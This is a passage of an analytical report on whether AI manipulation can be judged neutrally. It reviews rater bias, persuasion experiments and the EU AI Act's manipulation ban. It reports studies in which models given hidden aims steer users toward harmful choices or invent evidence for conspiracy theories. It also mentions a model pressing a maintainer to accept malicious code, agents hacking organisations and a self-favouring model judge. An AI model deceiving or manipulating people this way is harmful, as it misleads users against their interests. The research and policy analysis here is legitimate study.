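"Manipulative" was only one of the six items, so part of the shift may simply reflect support or opposition. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) analysed the word separately in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*. In one scenario, which 403 Americans read, a man sways your vote against the mayor. He is either a close friend who shares your worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview you don't know, and he either gives reasons or doesn't. In the other, which had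 428 readers, a phone app gets you to eat better, either by sending messages with reasons or by flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. A local health centre recommends the app, and you either know that the centre's mission matches your interests or don't know whether it does.

People rated how manipulative the influence was from 1 to 100. Ratings were lower when the source was like-minded and when it gave reasons. The regression weights were −7.7 and −9.1 in the voting scenario, and −8.9 and −11 for the app, so having a like-minded source mattered nearly as much as giving reasons. A follow-up with 382 people separated the effect of a shared worldview (−6.3) from that of familiarity (−2.7).

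These experiments vary the source but not the aim, and they compare an ally with a stranger rather than with an opponent. Suspecting an ally less may also be sensible, if allies are less likely to work against you.

### When the cause changes what people see

*‘They Saw a Protest’* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) gives reason to doubt that asking raters only about facts, as Oppenheim would have advised, is enough to avoid the problem. All the viewers watched the same video of a demonstration. Half believed that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and half that they opposed the US military's policy on gay service members and were outside a recruitment centre.

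Viewers disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, depending on their own values and the supposed cause. Among people with hierarchical and communitarian values, 39% saw the protesters block pedestrians at the clinic and 74% saw it at the recruitment centre. Among egalitarian individualists, the figures were 76% and 45%. Raters will rarely get a more value-free question than whether somebody blocked a door. A checklist of manipulative cues could suffer from the same effect, particularly for a cue such as pressure, which is harder to see.

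Moral judgement also affects whether people see an intention. Experimental philosophers have asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, and who doesn't care either way. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally if the effect is good. Several definitions of manipulation require an intention, so a rater who dislikes the outcome may be more likely to find one. There seems to be no experiment that changes only the morality of the outcome and asks whether people still call the influence "manipulative".

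### People judging chatbots

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AI messages. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, assigned at random. The chatbot used facts and evidence and was instructed to hide its goal. Participants said before the chat how much they supported the policy, and afterwards they rated the statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" from 1 to 7.

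The more people already supported the policy, the less manipulative they rated the chatbot. Each additional 50 points of prior support, on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with a rating 0.47 points lower, so a full supporter would rate the chatbot almost one point less manipulative than a full opponent would. By comparison, showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, raised the rating by 0.62 points. People with more prior support also had a better opinion of the campaign's methods, by 0.72 points on a 7-point scale for each additional 50 points of support.

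However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr controlled for prior support and could not assign it at random. Opponents thought of more counterarguments, and those who raised them with the chatbot may have had a more combative conversation. The experiment could fairly easily become a proper swap test if the chatbot argued for a policy with half the participants and against it with the other half.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of the word "manipulative" for AI messages. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether people regard persuasive tactics as legitimate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants rated the ethics of three persuasive AI agents. The one seeking charitable donations generally received the highest ratings, and one called MakeMePay received the lowest, but the agents may have differed in ways other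 than their aims.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger study of perceived political slant, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations comparing anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

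This result helps balance the evidence from the nudge experiments. If people complained only about the other side, Democrats should not have seen a slant in their own favour. The parties mostly agreed on the direction of the slant but differed over its size. But slant is not manipulation, and a Democrat may recognise that an answer leans left and still think it honest.

Asking the models to be neutral made them seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. Harrison quotes Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, as saying that neutrality is "not a panacea", because what people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong. A carefully balanced tone can also favour the status quo.

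People also tend to choose chatbots that match their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot; 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If supporters of a cause are less inclined to feel manipulated, a company that relies on complaints will receive the fewest about chatbots that match their users' politics.

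### Models judging both sides

A model judge has political leanings too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 41 models' answers to survey questions with those of 60,000 Americans and found that even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. A model might still label messages evenly, as a judge with firm political opinions can, but someone has to test whether it does.

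*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models' analyses of international conflicts by swapping the countries in otherwise identical scenarios with the same legal assumptions. Every model was less even-handed about countries in tension or at war with each other than about fictional countries or ones without a recent conflict. The differences were mostly in framing and attribution. Some models were uneven largely because they declined to answer or disputed the scenario when it put one country in a given role, but not when it put the other there.

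The fictional countries are an important control. Models' arguments often differed between two fictional countries as well, and sympathy for one of them could not explain the difference. Without this baseline, researchers would mistake ordinary variation for favouritism.

Models' judgments may also depend on who is speaking. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how far four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, agreed with the same texts under different attributions. All four agreed less when the text was attributed to a person from China. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

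None of these studies had a model decide whether a message was manipulative, so whether models apply that label evenly across political views remains untested. Kran and colleagues' Gemini judge was lenient towards self-promotion by Gemini models, which is a small sign that the problem could extend to such labels.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies the idea to the chatbot's own conduct. Under its definition, a model engages in political manipulation when it treats mirrored left-wing and right-wing prompts unevenly, for instance by adding caveats to only one side's case. Each answer may be defensible, and the pattern shows only across many answers, so a rater who sees one message at a time could never find it. Many people would call this bias and keep "manipulation" for something worse. People can also disagree about which prompts mirror each other.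 A request to criticise Islam and a request to criticise Christianity have the same structure, but someone who thinks one group of believers faces far more hostility may not accept that a fair model must treat the requests alike.

### A bias to remove, or part of the meaning?

If a proper swap test on AI messages found the 30-point gap of the power station example, Tannenbaum and colleagues would probably call it a bias and recommend hiding the cause being promoted, since that made the partisan difference disappear in their studies. A laboratory could replace the name of a policy with "Policy X" before raters see the transcript. This would work for a false deadline but badly for an appeal to fear, because raters can't tell whether a fear is excessive without knowing the danger.

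A balanced panel is easier to arrange but only partly corrects the bias. In the first nudge study, very liberal people leaned 0.62 standard deviations towards their side and very conservative people leaned 0.26 towards theirs, so a panel with equal numbers of each would still favour nudges with liberal aims by 0.18. Tannenbaum and colleagues also suggest showing people applications from across the political spectrum together, which makes it easier for them to notice and discount their own bias.

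The rival reading is that aims belong to the concept, so a judge who ignores them gets the verdict wrong. A judge who can't see the aim can't distinguish a friend who shames a man out of driving home drunk from one who shames him into it. If the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that inducing guilt about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative, these two friends deserve different labels. Baron's account also supports this reading, because it holds that the ends of influence help determine whether it is excessive.

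This reading justifies less partisanship than it might seem to. Klenk's definition and Kenton and colleagues' both make a system's purpose relevant, but a rater can establish that a chatbot was trying to make sales without approving or disapproving of that aim. A rater who calls a message manipulative because it promotes tax breaks would have to defend the label by holding that tax breaks are seriously immoral, and few opponents of tax breaks go that far. Many people do hold such a view about abortion. Someone who believes that abortion is killing may think that a message shaming a woman out of it produces only the guilt she ought to feel, while someone who believes it is her right will think the guilt baseless and the message cruel. Their dispute over the label is then partly a dispute over abortion, and hiding the message's subject from them would conceal that dispute without settling it.

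The swap test alone can't distinguish the two readings, because both predict that the verdict will change when the cause does. The simplest addition is to show raters both versions side by side and let them revise. People who discover a bias in themselves should want to even out their ratings, whereas people who think the aim matters should keep the difference and be able to explain it. Researchers could also change only the sponsor, as in the Bush and Obama study, because a good aim doesn't become a bad one when a different president pursues it. They could also use aims on which nearly everyone agrees, as in the two drunk-driving cases. If both liberals and conservatives said that only the second friend was manipulative, and still said so after comparing the cases, that would be good evidence that aims are part of the ordinary concept.

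So far the evidence favours the bias reading for party politics. The example still affected participants in the nudge studies after they were told to set it aside, and viewers of the protest disagreed about what had physically happened. A defender of the other reading could say that an example gives a fair hint of how officials will use a nudge, but that doesn't explain the disagreement about the protest. The question is still open for aims that people consider gravely wrong. In the meantime, a laboratory that has to label political messages could show its raters each message with its reverse, and publish the differences in their ratings that they are willing to defend.

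## Can effects on beliefs and behaviour serve as a neutral test?

Raters who disagree about whether a message is manipulative may still agree about how it affected its readers. A laboratory could therefore drop labels such as "manipulative" and measure how much its model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* presents a research programme that aims to make influence over humans a "measurable, governable property of AI systems".

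### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, such as "I should follow a plan to give up smoking this month", from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign them either to talk to an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, whose members usually chat with an AI about something irrelevant. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference between them at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

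Suppose 400 smokers take part, 200 in each group. Average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among those who talk to the health assistant. It also rises from 40 to 43 among those who chat about gardening, perhaps because the question itself made them think about their smoking. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

(55 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12 points

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the standard error is √(20²/200 + 20²/200), or 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16.

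The calculation is close to value-free, because nobody had to decide whether the assistant was honest or whether smokers ought to quit. It is also aim-neutral, since the same formula works for an assistant that encourages smoking, and judge-neutral, since two statisticians who apply it to the same data will get the same answer. But we can't tell from an average how much the effect varied between smokers. An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that a fifth of the smokers moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

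### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare recent AI models with skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after exchanging messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

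The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, because the best of the tournament players, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the proposals and did an average of eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
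| Top players in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. The models normally wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' levels, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limited models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how far people moved (R² = 0.89).

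The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

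*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes this study as part of two years of work by the institute, which includes dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports other results from this work. In a 2025 experiment with 42,300 British adults, conversations of about ten minutes moved political attitudes by an average of 9.4 points, and 36% to 42% of the shift remained a month later. In another experiment, a single conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

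### Which effect to count

The petition result comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information changed attitudes, as in earlier work, but the study found no sign that it drove behaviour. So a laboratory that wants one number for its model's influence has to choose whether to measure opinions or signatures, and whether to measure them immediately or months later. That choice need not be a moral one, but a company could easily choose the outcome on which its model has the smallest effect.

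These experiments also paid people to talk to models that had been instructed to persuade them. They show what a model can do, but a smoker needs to know what his assistant does without that instruction. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the effects in these studies have not carried over into the real world. A company could measure its assistant's effects in ordinary use by randomly giving users different versions, but the public may object, as it did to Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' moods.

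### Equal effects, different verdicts

Suppose researchers solve all these problems, test the three messages to the smoker on separate groups, and find that each makes people 12 points more willing to follow its advice than the control group. The three messages have the same effect size, even though one group has picked a date to quit, one has bought a plan from the assistant's provider and one is drinking a tea that doesn't work. A fourth message that failed would score zero, however manipulative it was. Such failures may be common, as suggested by Google DeepMind's finding that more manipulative cues did not reliably mean more success.

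A real experiment came close to this result. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed by extra training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size with either version. According to the researchers' fact-check, 91% of the theories were false, so the chatbot changed beliefs by about as much when it was usually misleading people as when it was usually correcting them.

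In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But a large change of mind can be a sensible response to good evidence, so the size of individual changes doesn't identify manipulation either.

A cap on influence of, say, five points per conversation would forbid both kinds of chatbot. It would also forbid OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed that model to promote the theories, but it mostly argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

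The AI Security Institute introduces its research with cases such as extremists using AI for recruitment, and a model that tried to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. These cases are alarming because of the purpose of the influence, which effect size doesn't measure. To tell good advice from bad, researchers have to add a criterion, such as whether the influence makes beliefs more accurate, whether it serves the person's interests, or whether the person would endorse it on reflection.

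| Measure | Quitting date | Paid plan | Useless tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on willingness to follow the advice | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Accuracy | True | True, but silent about who profits | False |
| The smoker's interests | Better off if he quits | Depends on the price and the results | Worse off if he relies on it |
| Endorsement once he knows everything | Likely | Uncertain | Very unlikely |

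### Accuracy

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure. One participant in the study of conspiracy theories began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the inventions. Forecasters score such beliefs by squaring the difference between a person's confidence and the truth, which counts as 0 for a false claim and 1 for a true one. This person's error went from 0.24 to 0.98 and then to 0.01. The score distinguishes the two conversations, as long as everybody accepts that the theory is false.

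Researchers can also check the individual claims a model makes. Costello and colleagues had one model extract the factual claims from each conversation and another, with web access, rate their accuracy from 0 to 100, counting ratings below 40 as false. In one experiment, when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against the theories stayed at about 11 points.

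This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit harmful influence without limiting all influence, and it did not require a definition of manipulation. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model never really argued for the theory. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts.

But even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under this instruction, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points. The model could still pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice known as paltering. Checking each claim for accuracy will miss this, and it will also pass the message about the paid plan, which contains no false statement. To catch either, someone has to decide what an honest speaker ought to have mentioned. Most people would want to know that the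 assistant's provider makes the plan, but fewer would insist on a list of every cheaper alternative.

Researchers also cannot rely on the audience to notice false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty when a larger share of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). They also found that false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

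On other questions, people disagree about what the truth is, or whether there is one. The theories that participants chose included a laboratory origin for COVID-19, on which well-informed people still differ, so judges may disagree about whether a change in belief made a participant more accurate. The policy experiments are even harder to judge, because a fact-checker can assess a claim about how often facial recognition misidentifies people but can't settle whether the police should use it.

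Inaccurate arguments can also lead to accurate conclusions. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its supporting claims were false. That may matter little to someone who cares mainly about what people end up believing, but it will matter a great deal to someone who thinks lying is manipulative whatever the result. Choosing whether to score claims or conclusions therefore means favouring one of these views.

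### The person's own interests

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, decided in advance what was in participants' interests. They gave 233 participants imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had four options, and the researchers had designated one as optimal and the other three as harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

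The control group's assistant was instructed to benefit the user. A second assistant had a hidden aim. It scored 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the optimal one. A third assistant had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial problems | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
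|---|---|---|
| Told to benefit the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different financial figures (35.8% for the control group and 62.3% for the hidden aim), but the gap is large either way. The tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, so a test based only on tactics might have underestimated the effect of the assistant that was given none.

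Because the researchers fixed the standard beforehand, they could not adjust it to suit the results, and anyone can apply it to the data and get the same count. The test is openly value-based but also judge-neutral. Whether it is the right test depends on the options. One harmful financial option was a product that did not exist, and hardly anyone would dispute that choosing it was harmful. Another was a product with more features than the user needed, at a price above the budget, but some people sensibly decide to spend more after looking at a better tracker. More than a quarter of the control group switched to a harmful financial option after talking to an assistant meant to help them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be responsible, but some participants may have had different priorities from the researchers.

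The emotional problems leave more room for disagreement. The optimal option was always some form of active coping, such as taking specific steps and seeking support, and the harmful options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Research links active coping to better mental health on average, but a person who withdraws from a friend after the tenth quarrel may know something about the friendship that the average doesn't reflect.

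Asking people whether the AI helped them is a poor substitute. In the financial problems, 86.8% of those who had talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim called it helpful. It would be better to record people's own goals in advance and follow them for a year to see whether they meet them. For the smoker, researchers could track cigarettes, money and days of illness.

Researchers would still need a view about what makes someone's life go well. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies in which people came to seek AI companionship more while enjoying it less. The companion serves their interests if those interests consist in getting what they want, but not if they consist in enjoyment. Smoking raises the same problem. A man of 80 who knows the risks and loves his evening cigarette may reasonably put pleasure ahead of a few more months of life,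 and a doctor may reasonably advise him to stop. If an AI assistant persuades him to quit, a researcher who counts years of life will record a benefit, while one who counts enjoyment may record a loss.

### What the person would endorse on reflection

Letting people judge for themselves once they know how they were influenced seems to avoid these problems. Linch (2026) uses this kind of standard in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* when warning that AI could entrench preferences that "a better reflection process" would not have produced.

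To measure endorsement, researchers could tell people everything relevant about the influence and ask them again. Suppose they tell each group of smokers who profits, what the assistant's instructions were and what doctors know about the remedy. The plain message's 12-point effect might fall to 11 points, the sales message's to 4 and the tea message's to zero. The share of the effect that remains would then distinguish three messages that initially had the same effect.

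Costello and colleagues did something similar for ethical reasons. They told everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory had the same kind of corrective conversation, but their new doubts persisted. Two effects of similar size therefore differed in whether they lasted once people learned how they had been influenced.

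However, the second conversation was also persuasion by an AI. If it had only undone the first, belief should have returned to its starting point rather than dropping below it. People may have been right to become more sceptical of a theory that had needed invented evidence, or GPT-4o may simply have persuaded them again. A fairer test would give people the facts about the influence and the best case for each side, and let them think for a few days. It would also need a control group that waited equally long without being told anything. The expert-persuader study shows how much of an effect disappears anyway, so without a control group, people who had forgotten an argument could be mistaken for people who had rejected it.

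Somebody also has to decide what people should learn before they reflect. One obvious candidate seems to be the fact that they were talking to an AI, particularly since Faisal reports that one added instruction cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed this from nearly 90% to under 5%. Another is the seller's profit, but a smoker who hears about it may angrily cancel a plan that would have saved his life. One observer will conclude that he never really endorsed the plan, and another that resentment has clouded his judgement. Linch's word "better" raises the same difficulty, because people who disagree about good reasoning will disagree about which process of reflection is better.

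The influence may also change the person who does the reflecting. Suppose the assistant invents a tearful message from the smoker's daughter and he quits in shame. Five years later, healthy and fond of running, he learns the truth and is glad that the assistant lied. The influence was in his interest and he endorses it completely, but most people would still say that the assistant manipulated him. If they are right, his endorsement may show that he has forgiven the manipulation, or even that it was justified, but not that it never happened. If researchers had asked him on the night of the lie, he might have given the opposite answer, and they would need a reason to trust that answer over his later one.

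## How laws and company rules for AI draw the line

A regulator has to decide which AI systems companies may sell before it can know whether a smoker will be glad, five years later, that an assistant lied to him. It also has to write rules that other people can apply. The European Union's AI Act tries to do this with a ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

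The first proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the amended draft left its central terms undefined, and the final Act doesn't define "manipulative", "deceptive" or "significant harm" either. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains these terms most fully. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

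The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing some other rules and banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

### The European ban, element by element

To find a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish every element in the table and a plausible causal link between them. Only some of the elements are questions of fact.

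| Element | What the authority has to establish | Fact or value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Fact for hidden images and false claims; value judgement for "manipulative" |
| Objective or effect | The technique aimed to distort behaviour, or did so | Fact, once "distort" has a meaning |
| Material distortion | The person took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the impact was more than minor | Fact for the changed decision; value judgement for "distortion" |
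| Impaired decision | The technique appreciably reduced the person's ability to make an informed decision | Value judgement, by a standard of good decision-making |
| Significant harm | The decision caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Fact for the injury; value judgement for "significant" |

Subliminal techniques are the easiest to check. The Commission's examples include images flashed too quickly to notice and messages masked by other sounds, and an engineer could find either in a file. "Purposefully manipulative" techniques are much harder to check, because the Commission describes them as aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. They can include influence that people notice but can't resist. A chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink, as Adams does, would therefore meet this part of the test, although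 the hidden-influence definition excludes Adams.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training rewards it for manipulating the people who rate its answers. It exempts behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The experiments researchers have proposed for detecting intent could help an authority recognise incidental behaviour.

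The requirement that a decision be changed is close to what persuasion experiments measure. A control group can show how many smokers would have bought the quitting plan anyway. But honest arguments change decisions too, so the line between manipulation and honest persuasion depends mostly on what counts as an impaired decision.

The Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour. Hardly anyone who buys a phone fully meets that standard, so the authority has to judge how far short of it a decision can fall and still count as informed. Franklin and colleagues proposed a four-part definition: comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last part makes the definition circular if an authority uses it to determine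 whether manipulation took place. The Commission comes close to the same circularity when it says that material distortion involves coercion, manipulation or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion.

The authority also has to decide whose ability to consider. The Commission borrows the "average" consumer from EU consumer law and applies it to the group that a system targets. A court uses its own judgement about how a typical person reacts, much as English judges do when they ask whether ordinary motives explain a gift. It doesn't need statistical evidence, such as a survey, that most people would have fallen for the technique. Where a system tailors its messages to one person, the authority may consider that person's ability instead.

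Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's factors for deciding whether it is significant include how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A bruise usually isn't significant. Even when many people are affected, the effect on each of them must be significant. If the health assistant misled a million smokers into overpaying by €40 each, the ban probably wouldn't apply, although the company would have gained €40 million. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still apply.

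Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The authority must show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because people with these vulnerabilities are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. The Commission describes exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, so a company's good intentions are not a defence.

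The parliamentary draft of 2023 also mentioned "known or predicted personality traits". Franklin and colleagues wanted to go further and protect people's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible they are, because they thought any list of exploitable traits would soon be outdated. The final text does not mention personality. This makes the rule easier to apply, since a person's age is less open to dispute than their suggestibility, but the rule does not cover a gullible man of 40. It also leaves out loneliness, which the Commission considers something anyone may experience. A lonely widower who gave an AI companion his savings would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), unless the companion had exploited a weakness due to his age.

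### Lawful persuasion

The Commission contrasts two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so with the customers' knowledge, to support them better, which the Commission calls persuasion. The other does so secretly and offers customers more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, which the Commission calls manipulation.

The two systems differ in how open they are and whose interests they serve, which the Commission treats as typical differences between persuasion and manipulation. It describes persuasion as giving people accurate information, explaining the system's objectives and leaving them free to decide. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so the sentence about the smoker's daughter is not manipulative merely because it moves him. But if the assistant had learned from its sales data that frightened fathers buy at two in the morning, and had waited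 until then to mention the paid plan, it would be doing much the same as the system that waits for the right mood.

Some of these differences are less reliable than others. The Commission writes that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, but few people would call a chatbot manipulative for openly asking for a donation to a children's charity, even though giving leaves the donor poorer. The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, such as those on data protection, as a sign of lawful persuasion. This is useful to a company's lawyers, but it makes the classification depend partly on what other laws already forbid.

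Consent matters too. In another of the Commission's examples, a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster is not manipulative if they know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier lives and away from bad habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that the ban doesn't cover this chatbot because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Users may suffer some discomfort while quitting, but the long-term health benefits outweigh it. The Commission doesn't say whether the users had agreed to the technique.

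If the same hidden images encouraged people to smoke, the harm would be obvious and the ban could well apply. This swap test is supposed to produce different legal results, because the ban depends on what the influence does to people and is deliberately not aim-neutral.

The example also shows that the EU separates two questions that moralised definitions combine, whether a system is manipulative and whether to condemn it. The Commission discusses the chatbot among manipulative systems that are not likely to cause significant harm, so calling a system manipulative doesn't settle whether it is illegal. Allen Wood might approve, since he wanted people to establish the facts before condemning anyone. But judging harm still depends on values. The man of 80 who knows the risks of smoking and loves his evening cigarette would not have been consulted, and he may not agree that the benefits outweigh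 what the chatbot takes from him.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the ban fits chatbots badly. A chatbot can deepen someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts it will prevent this kind. An authority looks for a technique that caused a decision, and here there may be no single objectionable message and no clear moment of decision.

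Franklin and colleagues had objected to the draft on related grounds, arguing that a system can change what people want long before they act on it, so a law about behaviour may come too late. They recommended covering preferences as well, but the final text refers only to behaviour and decisions.

The Commission's guidelines meet some of this criticism. They recognise that psychological harm may build up unnoticed, and they don't require it to appear quickly. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to harms including suicidal behaviour. In another example, a companion app is designed to seem human and keep people engaged, but is unlikely to cause significant harm because it avoids creating "unhealthy attachment". Since both apps are designed to keep people using them, an authority would have to decide when attachment becomes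 unhealthy, and people who disagree about the value of AI companionship will probably disagree about that too.

Krook is also sceptical of labels. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Krook cites growing evidence that such labels can deepen trust in a system, and a study in which some people still believed a chatbot was human after it had identified itself as AI. Someone who always remembers that a companion is software may still come to depend on it.

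In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed whether the list of bans needed changing. Its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes repeated concerns about AI companions and mental-health chatbots. The Commission answered that the most harmful ones may already fall under Article 5, and promised to watch the rest closely. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for new bans, but they also pointed out that nobody had yet enforced the existing ones, so their answer is weak evidence that the wording works.

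### Who applies the rules

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for a chatbot when the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it, and national authorities are responsible for most others (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If the smoker's assistant came from a start-up that had licensed another company's model, his complaint would normally go to a national authority. Many countries were slow to set up these authorities. By March 2026, the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

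The cases that have attracted attention so far have not been about manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other organisations, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These questions give little indication of how it would interpret "materially distorting" in a dispute over a sales message.

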